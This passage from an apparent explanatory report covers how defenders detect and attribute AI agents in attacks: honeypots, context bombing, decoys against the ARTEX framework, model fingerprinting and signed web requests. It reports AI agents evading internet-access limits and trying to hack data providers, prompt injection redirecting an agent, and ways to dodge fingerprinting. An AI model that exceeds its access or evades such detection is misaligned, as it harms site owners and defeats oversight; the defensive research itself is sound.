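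Operators can also prepare their agents to recognize honeypots. Pasquini and colleagues cite an experiment in which a hacking agent identified 97% of open-source honeypots when its instructions listed what to look for, and 19% when they didn't. Palisade and the Beelzebub researcher both used open-source honeypot software, which an operator could study in advance.

Suspicion also hinders the attacker. Tracebit, which sells decoys, found that merely telling an AI attacker that deception might be present cut its rate of complete takeovers from 20% to 3%. Tracebit has a commercial interest in that result, but an agent that treats every credential as a possible decoy will plausibly pass over some real ones.

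### Attacks that decoys miss

A public honeypot mostly attracts attackers who will try any machine they can find. GTG-1002's operators chose their victims, and OpenAI's agents went to Hugging Face because they were looking for information about their test. Neither had any reason to log in to an unknown server with a weak password. Reworr and Volkov acknowledge that their honeypots would not record the more sophisticated methods that attackers may use against better-protected targets.

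Defenders can partly fill this gap by placing decoys among their real systems, where a targeted attacker is much more likely to come across them. Tracebit plants fake credentials in its customers' networks and reports that these exposed two practice attacks on the games company Riot Games, the later one within minutes. However, a person who found a fake credential might use it too, so the alarm reveals an intruder but not whether it was an agent.

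Attacks are harder to classify when a person and an agent each carry out part of them. In Unit 42's campaigns, a person broke in and then handed control to an agent. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes a mixed tempo when a person directs an AI system, issuing a command and waiting for the result before issuing the next. A single median for the whole session would hide this mix, so analysts would do better to time each stretch of activity separately, as Unit 42 did. If a person only asks a chatbot for advice and types the commands, neither of Palisade's tests would reveal the model's part in the attack.

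Some detection systems miss AI agents because they have no category for them. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) tested two classifiers that sorted website visitors into humans and bots. One classified 39.1% of AI agents as humans, and the other 34.5%. After a third category was added for agents, the classifiers made no errors on agents in any of 30 runs.

That result does not apply to most honeypots. The classifiers relied on signs of browser automation, such as the pointer jumping straight to the spot it clicked, rather than signs of a model's reasoning. An agent that attacks through a command line has no pointer. An agent on a public website is also much less likely to be an attacker than one on a honeypot, and some legitimate agents identify themselves.

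### Whether the early counts still describe 2026

Palisade's figure of about one agent per million attempts fairly described the traffic reaching its servers up to December 2025. The campaigns Unit 42 reported and the spread of ARTEX show that it is a poor guide to how often attackers used agents in 2026.

Researchers have also found agents without setting decoys. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) searched the public records of a service that scans web addresses for threats. They found about 30,000 scans between November 2025 and September 2026 that may have come from agents, some of which they linked to OpenAI. The agents used the service to get around limits on their internet access. On three occasions, they tried to hack public data providers, including an Australian government website.

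All this activity overlapped with the last weeks of Palisade's published count or came after it, and a decoy server that waits for remote logins would have recorded none of it. However, the 30,000 scans cannot replace Palisade's rate, because they come from one service, many were only tentatively identified, and most were not attacks.

Agents may have become more important even while their share of attempts stayed tiny. The busiest address on Palisade's dashboard made 156,368 attempts, presumably with a simple script, while an agent that broke into a company and copied its database might make one, so counting attempts gives the script far more weight. For the same reason, a small share of ordinary web traffic would not show that agents are harmless. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026) reports that AI-driven traffic nearly tripled in 2025 while agents remained a tiny part of the total,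 but more than 95% of the AI-driven traffic was on shopping, media and travel sites.

Newer honeypots have not yet produced a better estimate of the rate. Pasquini and colleagues put a few of their decoys on the open internet and recorded real attacks by agents, including one built on a model and a framework they had not used in their experiments. They say such findings are still sparse and plan a larger network. Honeypots cannot show how much the rate has changed since 2025 until someone runs a larger network that does not depend on agents obeying planted text.

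### Acting against an attacker's agent

A defender who can place text in front of an agent can sometimes stop it as well as detect it. Schneier (2026), in *Prompt Injections for Defense*, describes a method from Tracebit called context bombing. The defender stores a forbidden request, such as one about biological weapons, beside passwords and keys. When a model with safeguards reads it, the model refuses and often abandons the attack. The text stays on the defender's own system and harms nobody else's, so this is among the least risky ways to intervene.

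A context bomb also works only on models that refuse some requests. BOSSAI's operator had already switched to models altered to accept any request, and Schneier expects more attackers to run such models themselves. A context bomb could also stop the wrong agent, such as one the company's own staff use to investigate the intrusion.

Other techniques target the attacker's own machine by exploiting the fact that an agent opens files and runs code it finds on its target. *ARTEX Honeypots* (David, 2026) describes seven decoys that the security company NebuSec built against the ARTEX framework. In laboratory tests, six of them ran NebuSec's code inside the agent's container, an isolated environment, in 33 of 36 runs. The seventh succeeded in all eight of its runs. None of the successful decoys used prompt injection, so a model trained to resist planted instructions would not necessarily be safe.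 Ayzenshteyn and colleagues also showed that defenders might gain access to an attacker's infrastructure.

This access could help with attribution, because the operator's machine may hold prompts, keys and logs. But the machine running the agent often belongs to somebody else. Anyone who had hacked back during the Hugging Face attack would have entered an application belonging to a Modal customer. ARTEX also has legitimate users, so a decoy built against it might run code on the computer of a security tester who had mistyped an address.

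American law gives private defenders little room to hack back. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids entering another person's computer without authorisation and makes no exception for victims looking for their attacker. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 permits defensive measures on a company's own systems, but not measures that gain unauthorised access to other people's systems or substantially harm them. Pasquini and colleagues consider running code on the attacker's machine a form of hacking back, so they regard techniques that do this as not generally usable.

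Redirecting an agent is risky even if the defender never touches the machine it runs on. An agent that accepts a new goal may pursue it in ways the defender did not foresee, possibly on a third party's network and with credentials it stole earlier. Investigators would then have to work out which of its actions followed from the operator's instructions and which from the defender's. Code that a defender runs on the attacker's machine can also alter the files that would have identified the operator. It is safer to keep the decoy's records intact and ask the hosting company to preserve the attacker's machine, so that the police can obtain its contents with a court order.

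## Recognising AI authorship and the model behind it

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believes attackers developed with AI. A zero-day exploit is code that uses a flaw before the software's maker knows about it. This one was a Python script that bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular open-source tool for administering computers through a web page, but only for someone who already had a valid username and password. Several well-known criminals were planning to use it against many targets at once, and Google thinks it may have stopped them by finding the script first and alerting the tool's maker.

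Google had "high confidence" that an AI model had helped find the flaw and write the exploit. It cited the structure and content of the code rather than a transcript or account record. It did not believe the attackers had used its own model, Gemini, and did not name another.

### The features that made the script look AI-written

Google mentioned five features of the script. A person could have produced each of them, and an attacker could have avoided each of them.

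| Feature | Could a person write this way? | Could an attacker avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Many docstrings (notes inside the code) that explain it as a teacher would | Yes, especially in code for beginners or customers | Yes, by asking the model for no notes |
| An invented CVSS score, the standard rating of a flaw's severity | Yes, but an attacker has little reason to | Yes, by deleting one line |
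| Tidy, textbook Python | Yes, and formatting programs tidy code automatically | Yes, by giving the model rougher code to imitate |
| Detailed help menus | Yes, Python has a standard tool for making them | Yes, by asking for a script without options |
| A neat block of code, named "_C", for colouring text on the screen | Yes, many hacking tools use coloured text | Yes, by asking for plain text |

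The severity score is the best clue. Nobody could have looked it up, because the flaw was still secret. A person might invent a score to impress a buyer, but a model trained on thousands of published security reports might add one because such reports usually have one. The other four features are weaker and not independent of each other. Someone who likes to explain things would probably write both the notes and the help menus, so finding both is weaker evidence than finding two unrelated features would be.

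Together, the features are good evidence that a model wrote much of the script, but poor evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked a model to write the code. Google had a separate argument that a model found it. The flaw was a logic error, an exception the developer had written into the code that contradicted the tool's own login rules. Automated scanners tend to miss such errors because they look mainly for crashes and unsafe input. Language models are good at spotting them, but so are experienced human reviewers.

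The same report contains a more convincing example of AI authorship. Attackers suspected of links to Russia used a malicious program called CANFAIL against Ukrainian organisations. The program contains filler code that hides what it does, and comments in the code point out which parts are unused. A person trying to hide the program's purpose would be unlikely to label the filler, but a model asked to write filler might add such comments because models often explain the code they write. The attackers could have removed the comments if they had read the code.

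### LLMmap, an early way to name the model

Knowing that a model wrote a script does little to narrow the search. To identify the model, investigators need a model fingerprint, a pattern in outputs or actions that distinguishes one model from others. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) introduced an early method for identifying the undisclosed model behind an application, such as a chatbot, from its answers to a few questions.

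The researchers began with about 50 questions and looked for two qualities. Different models should answer a question differently, and one model should answer it in much the same way whatever instructions the application's owner has given it. If d is the distance between two answers and E is an average over many cases, a good question q has

E[d(answer of model A to q, answer of model B to q)] as large as possible, and

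E[d(answer of model A under instructions s, answer of model A under instructions s′)] as small as possible.

Asking "Who created you?" can help identify a model even if it answers wrongly, as many do, because a consistent wrong answer can be as distinctive as a right one. An open model called SOLAR, for example, claimed to be GPT-3. Harmful requests also help because models phrase their refusals differently. A search procedure reduced 50 candidate questions to eight that worked well together.

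LLMmap then uses an existing language model to convert each question and each answer into a vector, a list of 1,024 numbers that represents the text. A small neural network combines the eight question-and-answer pairs into a single vector of 384 numbers, which serves as the fingerprint. The researchers trained this network to place fingerprints close together when they came from the same model under different instructions, and far apart when they came from different models.

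Finally, LLMmap compares the new fingerprint u with each stored fingerprint v, using the angle between them:

similarity = (u · v) ÷ (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

The method selects the model whose stored fingerprint is most similar. Users can cover a new model just by adding its fingerprint to the database.

In tests on 42 model versions, this method identified the correct one 91% of the time. Accuracy was 81.2% for models that were in the database but were not used to train the network. A simpler variant, which chooses from a fixed list and needs retraining for every new model, reached 95.3%. The test applications used instructions that had not appeared in training.

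An investigator can rarely ask an intruder's agent eight questions. A decoy could plant them in text the agent reads, but in the *Say Shibboleth* experiments, agents running on 2026 models recognised such text as prompt injection. An application's owner can also make the model harder to identify. When Pasquini and colleagues had applications replace their answers to two kinds of question, the method's accuracy fell by more than half, but it recovered when the researchers switched to other questions.

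### Fingerprints in code

Investigators can study a script left on a victim's server without querying the model that wrote it. In *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer*, Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues (2025) gave 4,000 programming tasks to eight models and collected 32,000 C programs. They trained classifiers on 80% of the programs and tested them on the rest. The best classifier was 95.4% accurate at identifying which of five models from different companies wrote a program, and 97.6% accurate at distinguishing GPT-4.1 from GPT-4o, two closely related OpenAI models.

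Comments were the strongest clue. Removing them lowered another classifier's accuracy on the five models from 92.7% to 85.5%. The explanatory notes Google found in the exploit may therefore help to identify which model wrote a script, as well as to show that a model wrote it.

The 4,000 tasks came from only 300 templates, so many of the test programs probably closely resembled training programs. Bisztray and colleagues also did not test deliberately disguised code. They cite earlier research on identifying human programmers, in which edits designed to mislead the classifiers succeeded in 99% of attempts. An attacker could ask a second model to make such edits.

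*Code Fingerprints* (2026) covers more languages than earlier work, comparing code by DeepSeek, Claude, Qwen and ChatGPT in Python, Java, C and Go. It mentions incident investigation as one use for the results.

### Fingerprints in an agent's actions

If an agent leaves no code behind, investigators may still have a record of what it did. Oderinwale (2026), in *Agent trajectories as programs*, studied published records of ten coding agents repairing software, covering about 300 tasks for most agents. She reduced each record to a sequence of actions, such as reading a file, editing it or running a test. A classifier matched new sequences to the right agent with 85.7% accuracy, compared with 11.1% by chance. Claude 4, for example, tended to read one file after another, while GPT-4o often went from a test to an edit.

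These agents differed in their frameworks as well as their models, and frameworks with a fixed routine were almost perfectly identifiable. The 85.7% figure therefore partly reflects differences between the frameworks. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which ran in the same framework, were the hardest to tell apart.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, separated the model's influence on an agent's behaviour from the framework's by running 24 models from eight families in each of three frameworks. The models included recent ones such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Each agent received three small programming tasks, each in a normal and an altered version. In one altered version, the first test run fails with a temporary error. Some agents try again, while others look for the cause or change the code. The researchers converted each set of six runs into 272 measurements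 and compared them with 15 earlier sets from every model. They identified the right model 91.4%, 96.3% or 98.9% of the time, depending on the framework.

This method is for customers who suspect that a service has secretly substituted a different model, as the reseller GTG-50021 did. Such a customer knows the framework and chooses the tasks, whereas an investigator may not know the framework or the instructions and cannot give an intruder's agent a programming exercise. A decoy that fails once with a temporary error might provoke a similar reaction, but the researchers did not test this.

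A website can identify the model behind an agent without setting it a task. Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, had 14 models complete 1,050 tasks on Wikipedia and Amazon while a hidden script recorded clicks, scrolling, typing and the time between actions. The average F1 score for identifying the models, which accounts for both missed and false identifications, was between 73% and 79% on the four sets of tasks, compared with about 7% by chance. Scores for individual models ranged from 45% to 97%.

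The timing of actions was the most useful clue, but the classifier needed to observe many actions. The average score was 27% after ten recorded events and 72% after 100. An agent that enters a network with a stolen password and quickly copies one file might take too few actions to be recognised.

### Fingerprints in encrypted traffic

Someone who can watch an agent's connection to its model may be able to identify the model without decrypting the traffic. Most services send an answer in pieces as the model generates it. Encryption hides the text but not the size and timing of the data packets, which vary with the model's speed and the way it divides words.

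For *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026), Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues sent 60 prompts to each of ten models 100 times, for 60,000 exchanges in total. Their classifier identified the model with 97.7% accuracy, averaged equally over the ten models. With 20 models, accuracy was 92%. Even two models built on the same base, one of which had extra training in scientific reasoning, were easy to tell apart.

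All the models were small open ones running on the researchers' own server. Pouryousef and colleagues therefore describe the result as a fingerprint of the whole system that delivers the answers, including the software around the model. The same model might leave a different pattern if another company ran it.

A victim usually can't use this method, because the victim sees the commands arriving from the agent but not the agent's conversation with its model, which takes place over a separate connection. The company hosting the attacker's machine could record that connection, as could police with legal authority to monitor it. Malware that contacts a model from the victim's own computer, as PROMPTSTEAL did, is an exception, though the address it contacts may already identify the provider.

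### Why laboratory accuracy overstates field performance

None of these studies tested its method on an agent breaking into a network. Their accuracy also fell quickly when conditions changed. For the first row of the table, Wang and colleagues repeated LLMmap's procedure with coding agents. The browser figures are F1 scores.

| Evidence | Original result | What changed | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
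| Answers to LLMmap's questions | 95% | Newer models answered through coding agents | 45–57% |
| Browser actions, six models | 80–83% | The agents used a different framework | 10–21% |
| Browser actions, 14 models | 71–81% | The agents visited a different website | 26–30% |
| Browser actions on a shopping task | 92% | The instructions prescribed how to browse | 44% |
| Encrypted traffic | 93% | The researchers reworded the prompts | 70% |

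Random guessing among six models would be right about 17% of the time, so a browser fingerprint learned in one framework was practically useless in the other.

A classifier that chooses from a fixed list of models will name one of them even when the real model is missing from the list, as OpenAI's research model would have been in the Hugging Face intrusion. Wang and colleagues tested whether their method could return "unknown" instead, using 16 known models and samples from four others. It correctly identified the known models 71% to 76% of the time, and wrongly attributed 12% to 15% of the samples from unknown models to known ones. LLMmap wrongly attributed 90% to 100% of the unknown samples.

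Longer lists of candidate models also make mistakes more likely. On one set of Wikipedia tasks, Lugoloobi and colleagues measured a score of 97% with two models and 78% with 14. *AICD Bench* (2026) argues that naming individual models becomes impractical as their number grows, and proposes identifying the model's family instead. That may be enough for an investigator who only needs to know which company to contact.

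Fine-tuning, further training that adapts a model to a purpose, makes models harder to tell apart. LLMmap's most frequent error was confusing Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct with another company's fine-tuned version of it. In *Beyond QA Matching* (2026), LLMmap's first choice was right for only five of the 22 models it had to match to their originals. This matters because attackers modify open-weight models, as the "abliterated" ones in the BOSSAI case show.

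Training one model on another's work can also make a fingerprint point to the wrong company. Oderinwale included a Qwen model that developers had trained on records of Claude 3.7 at work. Its habits and Claude's were about twice as close as those of other pairs of models. If an attacker ran the Qwen model on a private machine, an investigator who mistook its habits for Claude's might ask Anthropic for records that do not exist.

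Attackers' instructions are also a problem because they can be long and detailed. In the browser study, retraining the classifier on agents given the prescribed procedure raised the score again, to 96%. Retraining also largely cancelled the effect of random delays between actions. But the researchers knew which instructions and delays to use in retraining, while an investigator would have to guess them.

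Many attack frameworks use several models, as exploit_agent did. A fingerprint taken from the whole attack would mix the models' characteristics, and an investigator may not know where one model's work ends and another's begins. Wang and colleagues assume a single model and leave this case to future research.

Developers also release new versions every few weeks. Refitting the browser classifier takes about three seconds, but somebody first has to collect examples of the new model at work. The coding method performs nearly as well with nine reference sets as with 15. Nine sets require 54 runs for each model in each framework, or 3,888 for the 24 models and three frameworks in the study. If investigators discover an intrusion a year later, the provider may have withdrawn the version that carried it out, in which case nobody can collect new examples.

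### What a correct match is worth

Suppose the investigators at the pump maker overcome these problems and identify the model correctly. As before, they put the probability that the fictional group Tern is responsible at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Tern always uses this model, but so do a quarter of the other plausible attackers. A perfectly reliable match therefore multiplies the odds by 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4, which makes them even and raises the probability to 50%.

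Now suppose the method recognises the model only 75% of the time and mistakes another model for it 5% of the time. The match then multiplies the odds by

0.75 ÷ (0.25 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.05) ≈ 3.3

and the probability is 45%. These numbers are invented, but they show that even a perfect fingerprint would add little here. The limit comes from the number of other people who use the model.

Matching an attack to a commercial model helps investigators decide whom to ask. They can give the model's provider the time of the attack, the victim's domain name and some of the exact commands. The provider can search its customers' requests for these details and may find the account behind the attack.

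That account may not lead to the attacker, as in the cases of stolen keys. Google Threat Intelligence Group also describes automated systems that register new accounts for attackers as old ones reach their limits. If the match is to an open-weight model, there may be no provider to ask.

Recognising a framework's habits would narrow the list of suspects further, but only slightly if the framework is as widespread as ARTEX. A private framework would exclude many more suspects because few people use it. Investigators can look for these habits separately from the model's. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) kept the model the same in three open-source web agents and compared how each one set up encrypted connections, requested pages and behaved in the browser.

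If only 1% of the other plausible attackers had Tern's private framework, a reliable match with it would multiply the original odds by up to 100, raising them to as high as 25 to 1, a probability of 96%. But investigators could make this comparison only if they had already tied the framework to Tern in an earlier case, through evidence such as a server or payment.

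## Signed web requests that let an honest agent identify itself

Unlike attackers, many operators of AI agents want to be recognised, because a website that cannot tell their agents from an attacker's may block both. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is developing a scheme for these operators called Web Bot Auth. An agent using it adds a cryptographic signature to each request it sends to a website, and the site can then check which service the request came from.

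Defenders would benefit too, because every honest agent they could reliably recognise would leave them one fewer unexplained visitor to investigate.

### Why a browser name or an address is not enough

A visiting program names itself in its user agent, which a site cannot check and attackers can forge, as the FBI warned about ARTEX. Even honest agents have a reason to send a misleading name. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), the current draft of the standard, notes that an agent may use an ordinary Chromium browser and present itself as one so that pages display properly.

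IP addresses are little better. Most agents run on machines rented from cloud companies, which own the addresses and move them from one customer to another. An operator can publish a list of the addresses it uses, but little connects them to the operator rather than the cloud company. A private block of addresses is expensive and may have a bad reputation from its previous owner. An operator could also agree on a secret password with each website, but this is impractical for an agent that might visit any site.

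### One signed request

Suppose the shipyard's purchasing agent behaves properly this time and requests the pump maker's public page of pressure ratings. The agent runs on the servers of a company that owns the domain agents.example. The company has created a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and signs with it, and it publishes the public key, which anyone can use to check a signature but not to make one.

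In simplified form, the request looks like this:

| Part of the request | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Method and path | GET /pressure-ratings | The page the agent wants |
| Host | pumpmaker.example | The site it wants the page from |
| Signature-Agent | agents.example | The domain that publishes the public key |
| Signature-Input: covered parts | Method, host, path, Signature-Agent | What the signature protects |
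| Signature-Input: created and expires | 10:00:00 and 10:01:00 | How long the signature is valid |
| Signature-Input: keyid | A hash of the public key | Which published key to use |
| Signature-Input: tag | web-bot-auth | The scheme the signature belongs to |
| Signature | A long string of characters | The signature itself |

The method of signing comes from RFC 9421, *HTTP Message Signatures*, a general IETF standard from February 2024. The agent's software joins the covered parts and the other Signature-Input values into a single text, m, and computes

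signature = Sign(private key, m)

The pump maker's server rebuilds m from the request it received and computes

Verify(public key, m, signature)

The result is "valid" only if someone with the matching private key signed exactly that text. If anyone had changed the path or domain in transit, the server would have built a different m and the check would have failed.

To get the public key, the server downloads a key directory over a secure connection from a fixed location on agents.example. It keeps a copy to avoid downloading the directory for every request. If the directory is unavailable and the server has no copy, the server should treat the request as "unverified" rather than "invalid", because a fault at the operator's end is not evidence against the visitor.

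A careless check could create a false flag. Suppose an attacker publishes a key on their own domain, and the pump maker's server stores it. The attacker then signs a request with that key but names agents.example in the Signature-Agent line. A server that looked up the key without checking which domain had published it would accept the signature and wrongly blame the company behind agents.example. That company could do nothing about it, because the server would never consult its directory. Meunier and Major therefore require servers to look up the key and the domain together.

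The expiry time limits the harm if someone copies a signed request and sends it again. The draft recommends a maximum of 24 hours. According to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026), Cloudflare, an American company that carries traffic for many websites and first proposed the scheme, suggests about a minute.

The draft does not require the signature to cover the request's method or path, and the signature covers the body (such as the contents of a submitted form) only if the agent adds a hash of it. Someone who copied a signature that covers only what the draft requires could attach it to a different request to the same site until it expired. Before blaming the signer for an attack in the body of a request, investigators should check that the signature covered the body. They also need a saved copy of the public key, since operators sometimes replace their keys.

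### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with a key published at agents.example signed the covered parts of the request. As Meunier and Major acknowledge, it does not prove who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. A criminal can register a domain, publish a key and sign every request correctly, then abandon the domain and start again with another.

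The signature also does not identify the user. Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents, signs browser traffic from customers' agents with its own key, although Amazon plans keys for individual customers. An investigator with such a signature would have to ask Amazon which customer was involved. According to Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, sites can use a hashed user ID to act against one account behind a shared agent, but naming the person responsible requires other credentials.

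A valid signature also doesn't show that the agent is still doing what its user wanted. If a prompt injection on a web page made the shipyard's agent attack the pump maker, the agent's requests would still have valid signatures. Requests from anyone who had stolen the private key would have them too. The operator can remove a stolen key from its directory, but sites will accept the key until their saved copies expire, and the scheme has no faster way to cancel it. The signer may also not be an AI agent. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that an ordinary script can use an authenticated agent identity.

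A signature is still useful to investigators because it gives them a company to contact. But Web Bot Auth would probably not have helped Hugging Face in July, because OpenAI's agents worked through a hijacked application on Modal, which had no reason to sign requests in OpenAI's name. Many steps of an intrusion also fall outside the scheme, because the working group's charter in the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* covers only websites meant for people and excludes interfaces meant for programs.

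### Who signs and who checks

The standard is unfinished. The IETF set up a working group in October 2025 and planned to submit a specification for approval in April 2026, but the group did not adopt its first draft until 1 September 2026.

Part of the delay came from disagreement about whether the scheme was needed. According to minutes published by the IETF (2025), several participants at a meeting in Montreal asked the group to define the problem first. One of them, Brian Campbell, suggested a simpler alternative, mutual TLS, in which both ends of an encrypted connection prove their identity. Signing the request instead has the advantage that the signature stays with it when it passes through other companies' servers. Another participant, Jonathan Hoyland, warned that anyone can publish someone else's public key on their own domain. The current draft reduces this risk by requiring the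 signature to cover the domain named in the request, so nobody can substitute another domain without the private key.

Some companies began using the scheme long before the group adopted a draft, and Meta followed soon afterwards:

| Company | What it signs |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Requests from ChatGPT agent |
| Google | Some requests from Google-Agent, as an experiment |
| Amazon | Browser traffic from Bedrock AgentCore |
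| Meta | Some requests from its Muse assistant and a web crawler |

Meta began signing its Muse agent's web requests around 12 October without announcing it. Jérôme Segura, a researcher at the bot-detection company DataDome, noticed the signatures, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*.

Cloudflare checks signatures across its network, and DataDome checks Meta's signatures for DataDome customers. Vercel, Shopify and Stytch have also added support for the scheme. Google still advises sites to rely mainly on its published addresses and to treat signatures as an extra check.

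No company has published a measurement of how much agent traffic is signed, but other figures suggest that less than half was in October. *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026) reports a count by the security company HUMAN in which Muse made 59% of agent requests that month, and Meta and OpenAI together made 89%. Segura saw signatures on only a "relatively small number" of Meta's requests. Even if OpenAI and every smaller company had signed all their requests, most agent requests would probably have been unsigned. This estimate is rough because HUMAN and DataDome monitor different websites.

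### What a missing signature is worth

Meunier and Major write that a site learns nothing about a visitor from the absence of a signature. This is nearly true now, but it will become less so if more honest agents sign. For a visitor already known to be an agent, Bayes' rule gives

odds of malice after = odds before × (share of malicious agents that do not sign ÷ share of honest agents that do not sign)

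Suppose that one in every 1,000 agents visiting a site is malicious and that malicious agents never sign. These are invented figures, but they show how the evidence changes:

| Honest agents that sign | How far a missing signature favours malice | Probability that an unsigned agent is malicious |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 to 1 | 0.11% |
| 50% | 2 to 1 | 0.2% |
| 90% | 10 to 1 | 1% |
| 99% | 100 to 1 | 9% |

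Even when 99% of honest agents sign their requests, about 10 out of 11 unsigned agents are harmless. At that level of adoption, a missing signature could justify looking more closely at an agent but not accusing it.

Attackers would also adapt by signing with their own keys. If half of them did so while 90% of honest agents signed, an attacker would be only five times as likely as an honest agent to leave a request unsigned. But each signing attacker would have to use a domain, and investigators could examine its age and registration, as they did with the nine-day-old domain in the pump maker's case.

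The calculation does not apply to visitors in general. People's browsers do not sign requests, so a site that blocked all unsigned requests would also block its human readers. The site first needs another way to recognise agents, such as the behavioural signs that honeypots detect.

A missing signature would be much stronger evidence against a visitor that claimed to belong to a company known to sign all its agents' requests. If Google announced that it did this, an unsigned request claiming to be from Google-Agent would almost certainly come from an impostor. Sites cannot draw that conclusion while Google signs only some requests.

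Honest operators may also have reasons not to sign. A site can serve different content to visitors it recognises as agents. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) studies this practice and argues that declaring an agent will remain a liability for many operators until agents can prove what they are. A site can also use the declaration to refuse entry, which became an issue in two disputes over Perplexity, an American AI search company.

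### Perplexity's disputes with Cloudflare and Amazon

In August 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity of disguising its crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. Cloudflare had registered new domains, posted instructions for all crawlers to stay away, and asked Perplexity's service about the sites. The answers described their contents. Cloudflare also reported that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers, requests arrived from other addresses, labeled as coming from an ordinary Chrome browser. It estimated three to six million such requests a day.

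Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had mistaken traffic from BrowserBase, a cloud browser service it used only occasionally, for its own. It also argued that an assistant fetching a page to answer a user's question is not a crawler, and that sites should treat it like the user's own browser.

The test domains are good evidence that somebody fetched those pages for Perplexity, because the sites were new and nobody had advertised them. They do not show who sent the millions of other requests. Signatures could not have settled this either, since a company can use them to prove that it sent a request but not that it didn't send an unsigned one. Cloudflare acted on its own conclusion, removing Perplexity from its list of verified bots and blocking the disguised requests.

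Amazon took Perplexity to court over Comet, Perplexity's browser, whose assistant can shop on Amazon through a customer's account. The dispute became public in November 2025. Amazon complained that Comet presented itself as Google Chrome, and argued that a shopping agent should identify itself and respect a shop's decision to refuse it. Perplexity answered that the assistant acts with the customer's permission and should have the same access as the customer.

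A district court temporarily barred Perplexity's assistant from buying on Amazon, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban on 4 August 2026. Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot* reports that the judges thought Amazon was unlikely to prove that the assistant had "accessed" its servers in violation of hacking laws. In the court's view, the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) quotes the judges as also writing that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

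Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the assistant "uniquely reckless". On 10 September the court left the ruling in place, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. The appeal concerned only the temporary ban, and Begeek's *Perplexity force Amazon à accepter une nouvelle réalité du web* (2026) noted in August that the underlying lawsuit was continuing.

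Rijo (2026) concludes in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that no statute now lets retailers bar such agents. This goes further than the court's ruling, which was preliminary and concerned hacking law. The ruling also does not settle whether an agent has to identify itself.

If Comet signed its requests, the signature would show that Perplexity's software sent them. That would be compatible with the court's treatment of the user as the visitor, because the court was deciding who had accessed the site. The court's reasoning would be harder to apply to the Hugging Face intrusion, where no user had asked the agents to visit the site.

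Signing requests would also be harder for Comet than for an agent in the cloud, because Comet runs on customers' computers, and a private key copied to all of them would not stay secret for long. Perplexity could keep the key on its servers and sign each request there, but those servers would then have to handle a request every time an agent opened a page.

### Gatekeeping and privacy

Critics of Web Bot Auth worry that it will let a few companies decide which agents may use the web. Cloudflare proposed the scheme and checks signatures for the sites it serves. It has a financial interest in the scheme because it sells those sites ways to block crawlers or charge them for access, and a site can charge a crawler only if it knows whose crawler it is.

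The scheme itself does not give Cloudflare this power, because any operator with a domain can publish a key without asking permission, and any site can check signatures on its own server. The working group's charter also includes instructions to avoid bottlenecks and address the effects on the openness of the web. Cloudflare, however, requires an operator to register its key directory with the company before it treats the operator's traffic as verified. A small operator could therefore follow the standard exactly and still be blocked on a large part of the web.

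Signing also makes an agent easier to track, because sites that compare logs can see which pages the same operator's agents visited. This may not matter to a large company with millions of users, but it could expose someone who runs an agent from a personal domain. Meunier and Major advise operators not to tie keys to individuals. They also reply that an agent wishing to stay anonymous should not use the scheme, which is a fair answer only while sites still admit unsigned agents.

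### Anonymous credentials

Eric Rescorla, one of the participants who had asked the working group to define the problem first, later proposed an alternative. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) describes a way for an agent to prove that it belongs to an approved group without revealing which member it is. The working group gave this proposal and the signature draft 40 minutes each at its July 2026 meeting.

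The agent first registers with an organisation called an anchor. The anchor checks that the operator meets a published policy, such as being a registered company or paying $100, and issues a signed endorsement. When the agent visits a new site, it uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that it has a valid endorsement from that anchor without revealing anything else. The site, or a service working for it, then issues a credential that allows a limited number of requests.

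To stop one agent from collecting many credentials with the same endorsement, the proof includes a value called a nullifier:

nullifier = f(endorsement, site's domain, time period)

If the agent applies twice to the same site in one period, it produces the same nullifier and the site can refuse the second application. The agent produces a different nullifier at another site, so the two sites cannot use the nullifiers to link its visits.

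This answers much of the privacy objection and part of the gatekeeping one. A site can limit how often each agent visits but cannot selectively refuse one company's agents. But the anchors could become gatekeepers themselves, because sites would shut out an agent that no widely accepted anchor approves. A related system called PACT would cover people as well as agents. Google, Shopify and browser makers back it, but Montti (2026), in *Google And Shopify Back Cloudflare’s AI Bot Gatekeeping Initiative*, calls it a gatekeeping initiative by Cloudflare.

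Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that anonymity prevents sites from auditing an individual agent's behaviour and makes some abuse, such as trying stolen passwords on many accounts, harder to detect. An attacker could also collect several endorsements if registration is cheap. The proposal is at an early stage and has had little security analysis.

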